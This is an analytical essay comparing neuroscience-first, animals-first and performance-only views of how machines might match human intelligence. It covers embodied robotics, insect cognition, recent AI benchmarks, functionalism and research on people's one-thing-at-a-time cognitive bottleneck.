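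The timeline doesn't support that conclusion very well. By Brooks's dates, 84 percent of the time passed while cells and plants evolved, before the first fish appeared. The length of that period doesn't mean that engineers must master photosynthesis before they build a robot. Reasoning may also have evolved late because few animals had any use for it, rather than because it depended on everything that evolved before it.

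Brooks's robots are better evidence. He built them in layers, each of which linked sensors directly to motors. Genghis, a one-kilogram robot with six legs, had 12 motors and 12 force sensors. Its lowest layer made it stand, the next made it walk without sensing anything, and later ones adjusted its steps to rough ground and lifted its legs over obstacles. The top layers made it follow people by their body heat. Many small controllers ran at the same time, and no part of the robot held a model of its whole body.

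Another robot, Herbert, took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its vision system turned the robot until the arm faced a can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's controllers monitored the wheels and began the reach when they stopped turning. If somebody put a can in the robot's hand, the hand closed and the arm pulled back as usual. Brooks argued that the world is "its own best model", so a robot that looks at it often enough has little need for an internal copy.

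Brooks also considered another possible explanation for the timeline, that progress sped up because symbols were the key invention. If so, engineers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He rejected this because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That was a fair answer in 1990, and he accepted that evidence would have to decide whether his hypothesis was true.

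Later evidence counts against the strong form of this view. Brooks wrote that typed input and output were "no longer of interest", but language models have since learned a great deal from typed text alone. A defender can reply that the models get their grounding from the people who wrote the text, who had bodies. That may be true, but it would mean that a machine doesn't have to acquire its own grounding through sensors and motors.

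Brooks still defends embodied intelligence. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a recent post in which Brooks republished a paper he wrote on the subject in 2011 and said that "embodied AI" was having its moment in the sun.

### The embodied Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) proposed a version for animals, which a robot or simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Zador and 26 co-authors, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, wrote that no system was close to passing.

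They suggested working up through worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates, since laboratories already have detailed recordings of how these animals behave. Some groups now build models of animals from maps of their neurons, which a later section covers.

Zador and colleagues expected that matching animals' perception and movement would be most of the work of building general artificial intelligence, and that the step from there to human level would be "considerably smaller". This is the weakest part of their case, because chimpanzees see, climb and handle objects superbly but don't do algebra. Evolution took only a few million years to get from an ape to a human, but that is weak evidence of how long it would take engineers, who don't know what changed.

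The test is also stricter than the argument about intelligence requires. A robot that built a better dam than any beaver would fail because a judge could tell it apart from a real beaver. Although imitating a whole species matters to biologists, the argument depends only on the underlying abilities.

### LeCun's comparison with cats

LeCun is the best-known defender of the animals-first view. He left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). In a July 2026 talk, covered in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he said machines cannot do what a 10-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do". He pointed out that there are no household robots or "level five" cars, which could drive anywhere a person can. But in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026),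 he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain.

His technical argument concerns prediction. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which is possible because it can assign a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary. Video is much harder to predict because there are far too many possible next images to assign a probability to each one. When a cat pushes a glass off a table, for example, anybody can predict that the glass will fall and probably break, but not where each splinter will land.

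LeCun's alternative is a design called JEPA, for "joint-embedding predictive architecture". One network turns the video into a compact description that leaves out unpredictable details, and another predicts the next description. If the prediction also takes a proposed action into account, the system has what LeCun calls a world model. It can predict the results of several sequences of actions and choose the one that would bring it closest to its goal.

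Meta's researchers tested this on real robot arms while LeCun was still there. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on 62 hours of robot arm recordings. In two laboratories that were new to the model, it picked up objects and put them down in the right place in 65 to 80 percent of attempts, depending on the object. The model needed impressively little robot data, but a million hours is about 114 years of video, much more than a cat could see in its lifetime.

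"Cat-level" is also a vague standard. A cat can land on a narrow fence, but it can't follow a written instruction or learn to use a screwdriver. Language models have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so ranking both on a single scale makes little sense. LeCun's comparison is more useful as a list of missing abilities, mainly physical understanding and planning.

### How a desert ant finds its way home

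Desert ants show how much a very small brain can do. *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on Tunisian salt flats that offer few landmarks, and its brain has well under a million neurons. *Path integration in desert ants* (Müller and Wehner, 1988) describes an ant that wandered 592 metres in search of food and then returned about 140 metres in a nearly straight line.

The ant can do this if it keeps a running total of its movements. Suppose it walks a distance *d* at an angle *θ* measured from east. The position can then be updated with two sums:

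new east total = old east total + *d* × cos *θ*

new north total = old north total + *d* × sin *θ*

An ant that goes 30 metres east and then 40 metres north is 50 metres from its nest, since the square root of 30² + 40² is 50. It needs to store only two numbers, however long and crooked the journey. (The ant's neurons may well represent the same information in another form.)

Ants get their direction mainly from the pattern of polarised light in the sky. In *The Ant Odometer*, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006) investigated how ants measure distance. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder they glued stilts to the legs of some ants and shortened the legs of others, then let them all walk home along a parallel channel. Normal ants began searching for the nest after about 10.2 metres, those on stilts after 15.3 metres, and those on stumps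 after 5.75 metres. When ants made the outward trip on their altered legs as well, both groups searched at close to the correct distance. The ants were evidently using something like a step counter.

Machines can also navigate as ants do. Dupeyroux, Serres and Viollet (2019) built AntBot, a six-legged robot with a light-sensitive compass that found its way back after outdoor trips of up to 14 metres, with an average error of under 1 percent of the distance travelled. The ant is still ahead because it also finds food, avoids predators and copes with damaged legs, all with the same tiny brain.

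### What bumblebees learned about strings

A bumblebee has roughly a million neurons, about one for every 86,000 in a human brain. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* (Alem, Perry and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers put an artificial flower containing sugar water out of reach under a clear cover. A bee could get the reward only by pulling a string attached to the flower, which bees never have to do in nature. Few solved the problem unaided, but most learned when the researchers trained them in stages.

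Other bees learned by watching. Each observer sat in a transparent cage while a trained bee pulled the string ten times, twice on each of five foraging trips. The observer then had five minutes to try it alone. Of 25 observers, 15 solved the task (60 percent), compared with 2 of 25 bees that had seen no demonstration (8 percent). Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016), in *Correction*, fixed two bars in a chart and confirmed these counts.

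The bees may not have understood what the string was for. A 2024 follow-up study, *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks*, tested this by giving bees a choice between a connected string and a broken one. They preferred the connected string only after they had practised pulling strings, and they chose by matching what they saw to a remembered image, though they could still do this with strings of a new colour. According to the study, dogs and cats also fail such tasks without training.

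These experiments support the claim that animals can learn new physical tasks from a few examples, but not the stronger claim that they do so because they understand cause and effect.

### What robots could do in 2025 and 2026

Robots improved fastest at walking and running. Four-legged robots were already good on rough ground. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki and colleagues (2022) report that one completed an hour-long Alpine hike in about the time recommended for people. Two-legged robots caught up quickly. When Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025, only 6 of the 21 starters finished, and the fastest took 2 hours 40 minutes. A year later the winner, from the phone maker Honor, took 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than any person has run the distance. The race was on a road closed to traffic, so it tested legs and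 balance but not the ability to cope with unfamiliar places.

Handling unfamiliar objects was much harder. In *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence on their own equipment, without training it further. Over more than 300 trials, the robot got a little over 40 percent of the way through its task on average. It usually moved towards the right object but sometimes froze halfway or misjudged a height.

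In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence reported that a later model did better in unfamiliar homes. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. In homes it had never seen, the robot could put dishes in a sink and tidy a bedroom, though not every time. As the company added training homes, the model's score rose until it was close to that of a version trained in the test home itself. This is good evidence for the view that data is the main obstacle, although the company ran the test and gave credit for partly finished tasks.

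An outside test the same year, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, produced a weaker result. Researchers led by a Stanford University group set 50 long household chores in a realistic simulation and gave entrants 10,000 recorded demonstrations, 200 per chore. The winning entry scored 26 percent, again with credit for partly finished chores. Bumblebees did better at pulling a string after ten demonstrations, though that is far simpler than cleaning a kitchen.

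Some of the difficulty lies in the robot's body. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried out NEO, a household humanoid from 1X, while a human operator controlled it remotely. The robot took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A human was making the decisions, so poor reasoning can't explain the delay. A month earlier, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks wrote that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and that robots that learn from video get no touch information.

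### How much practice walking takes

Comparisons of how fast machines and animals learn are often unfair. The Financial Express article *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* contrasts a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours with a machine that needs millions of simulated miles. The article gives no source for these figures, and the 20 hours leave out the sixteen years the teenager has already spent seeing and moving.

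Learning to walk is a better comparison, because newborn foals and untrained robots both start with no practice on their feet.

| Learner | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn foal | about 1 hour | stands, and soon follows its mother |
| Robot in *DayDreamer* (2022) | about 1 hour in the real world | rolls off its back, stands and walks on a flat floor |
| Robot in *Learning to Walk in Minutes* (2021) | about 34 days in simulation | walks over rough ground and stairs |

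The *DayDreamer* robot used a world model, much as LeCun recommends, and learned about as quickly as the foal. Its designers helped by writing a formula that rewarded it for being upright and moving forward. The 34 days are the combined practice time of 4,096 simulated robots, which trained in parallel for about 1,500 rounds of 24 steps, with each step lasting a fiftieth of a second. A graphics chip completed all of this in under 20 minutes.

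Evolution gives a foal most of the circuits it needs to walk before it is born, so the foal does not really learn to walk in an hour. Zador and colleagues make this point about animals in general, and it weakens the claim that animals learn from little experience.

LeCun's own figures also complicate that claim. In an interview reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he estimates that a child is awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

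16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

That is about as much data as all the text used to train the largest language models. LeCun takes this as evidence that text alone is not enough, but it also means that a four-year-old has learned from a lot of data. The total is much smaller if we count only what a person takes in and acts on. Zheng and Meister estimate this at 10 bits a second, which comes to only 72 megabytes over the same four years.

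### Whether physical skill has to come first

Machines became strong at mathematics before they could do housework, so they did not have to acquire abilities in the order that evolution produced them. This is the simplest reply to the animals-first view. Similarly, engineers built planes that crossed oceans long before they could build one that lands on a branch.

Defenders of the view answer that human work is full of physical tasks. Nurses lift patients, electricians feel for loose wires, and chemists notice when a mixture looks wrong. This is a good argument against the idea that a language model could soon do every job. It is a weaker argument against human-level machine intelligence, which here covers intellectual work. A machine could design an experiment and have a technician carry it out. The technician's speed would limit the pace of the research, but the machine would reason just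 as well.

Another answer is that reasoning without physical understanding will fail in unfamiliar situations. This is the stronger argument because it implies failures in intellectual work as well. The argument would be much weaker if machines that had never controlled a body could do original work across many fields, including fields that depend on physical intuition.

Testing a robot in unfamiliar homes could settle the matter more directly. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to walk into a strange house and make coffee. In a convincing version of this test, outside testers would choose 50 ordinary homes unknown to the developer and name the day's chores on arrival. The robot would have to do the chores without a remote operator, as reliably as a person new to the house and with no more instruction.

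A robot that passed the test would show that machines had matched animals in the relevant skills. If it relied on a model that had already mastered language and mathematics, the animal skills did not have to come first. But if it had learned only by watching and acting, and its designers could then add language and mathematics with little further work, Zador and colleagues would have been right.

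## The view that machines can match human thought without anyone understanding the brain

People who hold this view care only about how well a machine performs. They think engineers can match human thought by building systems that learn, giving them enough data and computing power, and keeping whatever works. They therefore believe people can build things they do not understand.

### Evolution, aircraft and training

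The best example for supporters of this view is the brain itself, which evolved by natural selection. Mutations changed how animals' brains grew, animals with more useful brains left more offspring, and the process eventually produced people. So intelligence can arise without a designer who understands it.

Engineers have a much better way to search than evolution did, which answers the sceptic's objection that no laboratory has hundreds of millions of years or a planet full of animals to test. A mutation is a random change, and only the fate of an animal's descendants shows whether it helped. Back-propagation calculates which way to change every weight in a network at once. For a network with a billion weights, this takes about as much computation as three runs of the network, while trying each change separately would take about a billion runs.

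The rule that then changes the weights fits on one line:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is how fast the error rises as the weight increases. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, which is 2. Given 3, it outputs 6, but the correct answer is 12. If the error is the square of the difference, the slope is 2 × (6 − 12) × 3 = −36. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2.36 and the output rises to 7.08. Developers use refinements of this rule to train language models with hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody chooses the individual values.

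People who train a neural network often can't say how it works. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. When they analyzed the trained network, they found that it turned the numbers into sines and cosines and combined them with trigonometric identities, a method nobody had programmed. The network worked before anyone knew how. Networks that write essays are far harder to analyze.

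Aircraft are the usual engineering analogy. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without knowing how a bird's muscles or nerves work, and their plane's wings did not flap. Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"* uses cars to make the similar point that a technology inspired by nature need not copy every detail.

The analogy with flight is weaker than it looks, because the Wrights understood the part of flight that mattered. They measured the lift of some 200 model wings in a wind tunnel, and they got the idea of twisting the wings for balance from watching birds. Nobody has an equally clear account of what intelligence consists of. Still, the Wrights relied on wind tunnel measurements, and a good theory of wings came later. Machine learning researchers use test scores in a similar way, to find out which design works better without finding out why.

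### Multiple realisability

The philosophical basis for this view is multiple realisability, the idea that different physical mechanisms can carry out the same function. A mousetrap can use a spring, glue or a cage, and it is a mousetrap because it catches mice.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) applied the idea to minds in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967. He was arguing against philosophers who identified each mental state, such as pain, with one physical and chemical state of the brain. If they were right, a person and an octopus in pain would have to be in the same physical state, although their brains are very different. The theory would be false if even one mental state, such as hunger, occurred in both octopuses and mammals but had a different physical basis in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists.

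His alternative was to describe an organism by a table. For each combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of every action and every next state. A thirsty animal that sees water might drink with probability 0.9 and then enter a state in which it ignores water. Anything that follows the same table has the same functional organisation, whether it is made of neurons or transistors. Philosophers call this position functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the doctrine that what makes something a thought or a pain is its role in a system, not what the system is made of.

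The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes David Lewis's reply that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 03 the next. This reply saves a modest version of the theory Putnam attacked, but it also gives engineers what they need, because Lewis accepts that different mechanisms can do the same job. Putnam later turned against functionalism and came to think that two systems could share a mental state even if they were in different computational states, which would give engineers more options.

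More importantly for engineers, the argument shows that a second mechanism is possible, not that anyone can find one. Putnam noted that octopuses and mammals evolved eyes with nearly the same structure from different kinds of cells. If some mental function has only one good design, engineers may have to find that design too.

### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from the history of artificial intelligence in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first. But progress levelled off, and general methods that used far more computation overtook these programs. Computation kept getting cheaper, so the methods that could use more of it kept improving.

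In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of chess objected that people do not play that way. The same thing happened in the board game Go 20 years later, when the winning programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn their own features replaced programs that looked for edges and other shapes chosen by researchers.

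Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that researchers should not try to write them down. He argued that they should build in only methods for search and learning, which can then find those contents.

All these examples had a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a word correctly. Search and learning need one, and nobody has a good measure for choosing a research question. The history also doesn't show that the brain is useless as a guide. Convolution, one of the few built-in ideas that Sutton says modern vision networks keep, goes back to studies of the visual cortex in cats.

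In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models learn to imitate what people write, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

### Byrnes on complicated mechanisms with simple functions

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pays much more attention to neuroscience but also thinks engineers don't need a full explanation of the brain. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), he concedes that parts of the brain may work in ways that nobody will ever understand.

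One of his examples is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996 on a chip with reconfigurable wiring. A program tried random variations and kept those that were best at telling two tones apart. The final circuit used only 37 logic gates, which seems too few for the job. It behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, and some of its parts apparently influenced others through stray electrical effects instead of the wiring. Brains evolved too, and neurons have many more side effects for evolution to exploit.

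Byrnes's other main example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that produces rhythms in the stomachs of lobsters and other crustaceans. Researchers have mapped its connections and studied it for decades, but they still cannot fully explain how the rhythm arises. Yet a programmer who needs a rhythm can write one in a single line:

output = sin(2π × time ÷ period)

Byrnes generalises from this case that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and write code that does the same, however complicated the original mechanism. He is most confident about the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex. He regards it as a fairly uniform machine that learns to predict its inputs and to choose actions that bring rewards. He is less confident about instincts, because an instinct might help an animal in 500 situations and harm it in 499, and have no simple description.

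This leads him to claim that the principles of human intelligence may be easier to find than a complete explanation of a worm with 100 neurons. Researchers know what human intelligence can do, such as hold conversations and invent technology. But they have no good way to tell whether any given quirk of the worm is an accident or something that saves a worm's life once in five generations.

Another reason to expect a short description is that a learning rule can be far simpler than what it learns. The brain has about 17,000 synapses for every bit of information in the human genome, so genes cannot encode the strength of each synapse. They can only encode how the brain grows and learns, and experience has to supply much of the rest.

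The argument is weakest where it moves from the lobster's stomach to the cortex. Researchers can recognise a rhythm and write a formula for it, but they can't describe what a scientist's cortex does nearly as exactly. Byrnes admits that his belief that researchers already vaguely understand how the neocortex produces intelligence is only a "gut feeling".

### Whether present methods are enough

Byrnes also thinks that researchers have not yet discovered a key learning algorithm, and that language models will not reach human level without it. He disagrees with people who expect present methods to be enough with more computing power and modest improvements.

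Both positions appeared in the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay about why machines need so much more data than people. Byrnes accepted that a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours brings years of other experience to the task. But he pointed out that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. He argued that car companies would have used such an algorithm if it existed, because that would have been far easier than what they did.

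The essay attributes much of the gap to what people already know. In one experiment it cites, people finished a simple video game in less than two minutes, but took more than 20 when researchers disguised objects such as ladders, spikes and keys. The essay agrees with Byrnes that some algorithmic ideas are missing but expects them to resemble existing ones. It gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing system, with about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person.

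Byrnes replied that people who are blind from birth, and even people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. He estimates that vision supplies more than 99 percent of the sensory data that reaches the brain. This is good evidence that the volume of sensory data does not explain human learning, but inherited knowledge could still help explain it, because blind people have that too.

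### Why the brain is slow and parallel

The brain's parallel design may reflect what cells can do more than what intelligence requires. Neurons signal by moving charged atoms through membranes and releasing chemicals, and no animal has evolved metal wires. Each neuron can take only about 200 steps a second, so a brain that has to do more in half a second needs more neurons working in parallel.

A machine that can take more steps in a row may need fewer parts or less memory. To multiply two four-digit numbers in one step, a system could look up the answer in a table of 81 million entries. The method children learn at school needs only the 100 products of single digits, but it takes a few dozen steps. A brain can take only about 100 steps in half a second, so when it must react quickly, it has to rely on something closer to the large table. A processor that takes three billion steps a second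 can take 1.5 billion in the same time.

Some methods of seeing or reasoning might need thousands of quick steps in a row, so they could not have evolved for making fast decisions. This is speculation, since nobody has found such a method for vision, and today's best vision systems are highly parallel. Parallelism also has other advantages. For example, the brain saves time and energy by storing information at the synapses that use it.

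Fast serial hardware is more clearly useful for exact arithmetic, checking proofs and searching ahead, as Deep Blue did in chess. A human-level machine could combine a large parallel network with an ordinary processor for these tasks. Many language models already do this when they write a program and run it.

### Test results from 2025 and 2026

If this view is right, machines should keep gaining on people in intellectual work even while neuroscientists' main questions stay open. That has happened in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a test made up of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5 percent when the test launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and it then solved the only remaining problem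 that no machine had solved.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Errors on that scale could have hidden some early successes, but they could not explain most of the 90-point difference. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to many of the original problems. The test measures whether a model can answer hard questions posed by others. It does not require a proof or measure whether the model can choose a question and judge whether the answer matters.

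ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks. The system plays a series of small abstract games without instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. Its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people, who can solve all the games. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that the best model at the March release scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July.

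GPT-6 Astra's result depended heavily on its harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and remember between moves. The foundation published two scores on 3 September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which is the fair basis for comparing companies' models, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The higher score is also relevant here, because a human-level machine could use any supporting software. But the games are short and self-contained, and each has a goal that a player can discover. They don't involve long projects, other people or physical objects. The foundation does not claim that Astra has reached human-level intelligence.

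The research organisation METR measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *β* were 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at 77 percent of four-hour tasks and 23 percent of 64-hour tasks.

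| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three figures are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Two months later METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound.

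A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any job that takes an employee two days, because the people METR timed were new to the projects. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software.

### Whether success on tests carries over to open-ended work

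All three tests have clear goals and automatic scoring, while much intellectual work has neither. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear feedback or irreversible mistakes. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and the less messy ones. This is the best reply to the objection, though it covers only part of the range, since no task scored above 8 out of 16. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

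Automatic scoring can also overstate a model's ability. In August 2025, METR reported testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests 38 percent of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to use, mostly because it lacked adequate tests or documentation, or was poorly written. Later models can complete much longer tasks, so this result is weak evidence of what they can do. But it shows why experts need to review long projects from start to finish before anyone can claim that machines match humans.

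### Whether equal output shows equal cognition

Even a machine that did all this work might not think as people do. The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in 1981: a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a huge table of sensible conversations. It could give the same answers as a person, but few people would call it intelligent.

A machine that relied on such a table could not exist in practice. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible strings of 20 words. If one in a billion made sense, the table would need 10⁵¹ entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A real machine has to use general procedures that work on new sentences. Putnam thought that similar behaviour was at least some reason to suspect similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details.

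That does not prove that a language model thinks like a person, but people who care only about performance do not need it to. If a difference inside the machine makes it fail at some intellectual task, a good enough test can reveal the failure. A difference that never affects the machine's work has no bearing on whether it can do a scientist's job, though it may matter a great deal to whether the machine is conscious.

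### Where the three views part

| Point in dispute | Neuroscience first | Animals first | No understanding needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a match | having the functions that produce human thought | physical skill and common sense as well as abstract thought | doing the same intellectual work equally well |
| Whether builders must understand intelligence | yes, at least its essential functions | they should learn from how animals perceive and act | no, training and testing can find what works |
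| What today's machines lack | something the brain does that nobody can explain | a grasp of the physical world, and planning based on it | more computing power and modest improvements, or, for Byrnes, a new learning algorithm |
| Whether text can be the starting point | probably not, if the missing functions are not in the text | no, perception and action come first | yes, if it leads to general ability, though Sutton and Byrnes doubt that it will |
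| Why the brain is so parallel | thought needs that much computation | animals must sense and act quickly | neurons are slow |
| What would count most against the view | a human-level machine built while the brain remained unexplained | a human-level machine that had learned mainly from text | machines that keep passing tests but keep failing at long, open-ended work |

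## Why people think about one thing at a time

People can't work out a tip and plan a speech at the same time, even though the brain has 86 billion neurons. The slowness of neurons may explain why the brain uses so many at once, but it doesn't explain this limit. Psychologists attribute the limit to a central bottleneck, a stage of cognition that appears to handle only one decision or line of thought at a time. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that measure, to the millisecond, how long people take to answer very simple questions.

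### Finding a letter in a crowd

In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (1980), Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade asked people to look for a target among up to 30 coloured letters. In the easy version, the target was either a blue letter or an S, and the other letters were brown Ts and green Xs. In the hard version, the target was a green T among the same brown Ts and green Xs, so people had to find a letter with both the right colour and the right shape.

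Each extra letter added about 3 milliseconds to a successful easy search and 29 milliseconds to a successful hard one. With 30 letters, the easy search would take about 0.54 seconds and the hard one about 1.26 seconds. When the hard display contained no target, each letter added 67 milliseconds, a little more than twice as much as when it did. That is roughly what we would expect if people checked the letters one by one and stopped at the target, because they would check about half the letters when there was a target and all of them when there wasn't.

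Treisman and Gelade concluded that the brain detects simple features such as colour across the whole scene in parallel, but that people have to attend to each object in turn to combine its features. Later results made this division less clear. Jeremy Wolfe pooled a large collection of experiments in *What Can 1 Million Trials Tell Us About Visual Search?* (1998) and found that the time each additional item added to a search varied smoothly from almost nothing to large values, with no gap separating parallel searches from serial ones.

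### Scanning a list in memory

Saul Sternberg found a similar pattern in memory. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), he showed people a list of one to six digits and, about two seconds later, a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been on the list and another if it had not. Their average time fitted a straight line:

reaction time = 397 milliseconds + 38 milliseconds × number of digits on the list

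People took about 435 milliseconds to respond to a test digit when they had one digit to remember, and about 625 when they had six. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another, at about 26 comparisons a second. If each neural step takes 5 milliseconds, each comparison would have time for seven or eight steps.

Response time rose equally steeply with list length whether the answer was yes or no. If people stopped when they found a match, it should have risen half as steeply for "yes" answers. Sternberg concluded that they always scan the whole list, perhaps because stopping to check each result would take longer than finishing the scan.

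### Why rising reaction times do not prove serial processing

James Townsend, a mathematical psychologist, pointed out in the early 1970s that a parallel system can produce the same straight line. If a person compares the test digit with all six remembered digits at once, but must divide a fixed processing capacity among them, each comparison runs at a sixth of its normal speed. All six then finish after 6 × 38 = 228 milliseconds, the same time that six comparisons in a row would take.

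Reaction times can rise with the length of the list even when the comparisons run in parallel and don't share capacity. If the comparisons vary randomly in duration, the person has to wait for the slowest, and the slowest of six usually takes longer than the slowest of two. This model predicts a curve that flattens as the list grows, so Sternberg's straight line is evidence against it, but not against a model in which parallel comparisons share capacity.

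A better test varies the difficulty of each part of a task separately. Townsend and Nozawa (1995) developed this approach in *Spatio-temporal Properties of Elementary Perception*. For example, a person might have to process two items, each of which takes 100 milliseconds if easy and 150 if hard.

| | Both easy | One hard | Both hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item after the other | 200 | 250 | 300 |
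| Both at once, with separate resources | 100 | 150 | 150 |

In the serial case, the second hard item adds another 50 milliseconds. In the parallel case it adds nothing, because the person is already waiting for the first. A parallel system could still produce the top row if it instantly gave its freed capacity to the unfinished item, so even this test can't always tell the two apart. Townsend and Mario Fifić (2004) used the approach to study memory scanning and found that some people's times fitted a serial process and others' fitted a parallel one.

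### When a second response has to wait

A central bottleneck shows up more clearly when people respond to two signals in quick succession. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and then sees a letter. They say whether the tone was high or low and press the key that matches the letter. If the letter comes well after the tone, both responses are quick. If it comes almost immediately, the person responds to the tone at about the usual speed but to the letter more slowly, even though the two tasks use different senses and different muscles. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

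Harold Pashler's review *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994) explains the delay by dividing each task into perceiving the signal, choosing the answer and making the movement. Only the choice has to wait its turn. Suppose these stages take 150, 200 and 150 milliseconds, so either task alone takes 500. The person can't start choosing the answer to the letter until she has perceived it and has also finished choosing the answer to the tone:

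time to answer the letter = the larger of 150 and (350 − gap) + 200 + 150

With a gap of 50 milliseconds, the answer takes 650 milliseconds, 150 more than usual. The delay disappears once the gap reaches 200 milliseconds.

If this explanation is right, printing the letter faintly, so that it takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive, should delay the answer by 50 milliseconds when the gap is long. It shouldn't delay the answer when the gap is short, because the person would have been waiting during that time anyway. Making the choice harder should delay the answer whatever the gap. Pashler and others found both patterns, which is good evidence that the bottleneck comes after perception and before movement.

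The delay also affects well-practised actions. Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006), in *Central Interference in Driving*, asked people in a driving simulator to brake when the car in front did. They braked about 174 milliseconds later when they were given another simple task at nearly the same moment. A car travelling at 105 kilometres an hour covers five metres in that time.

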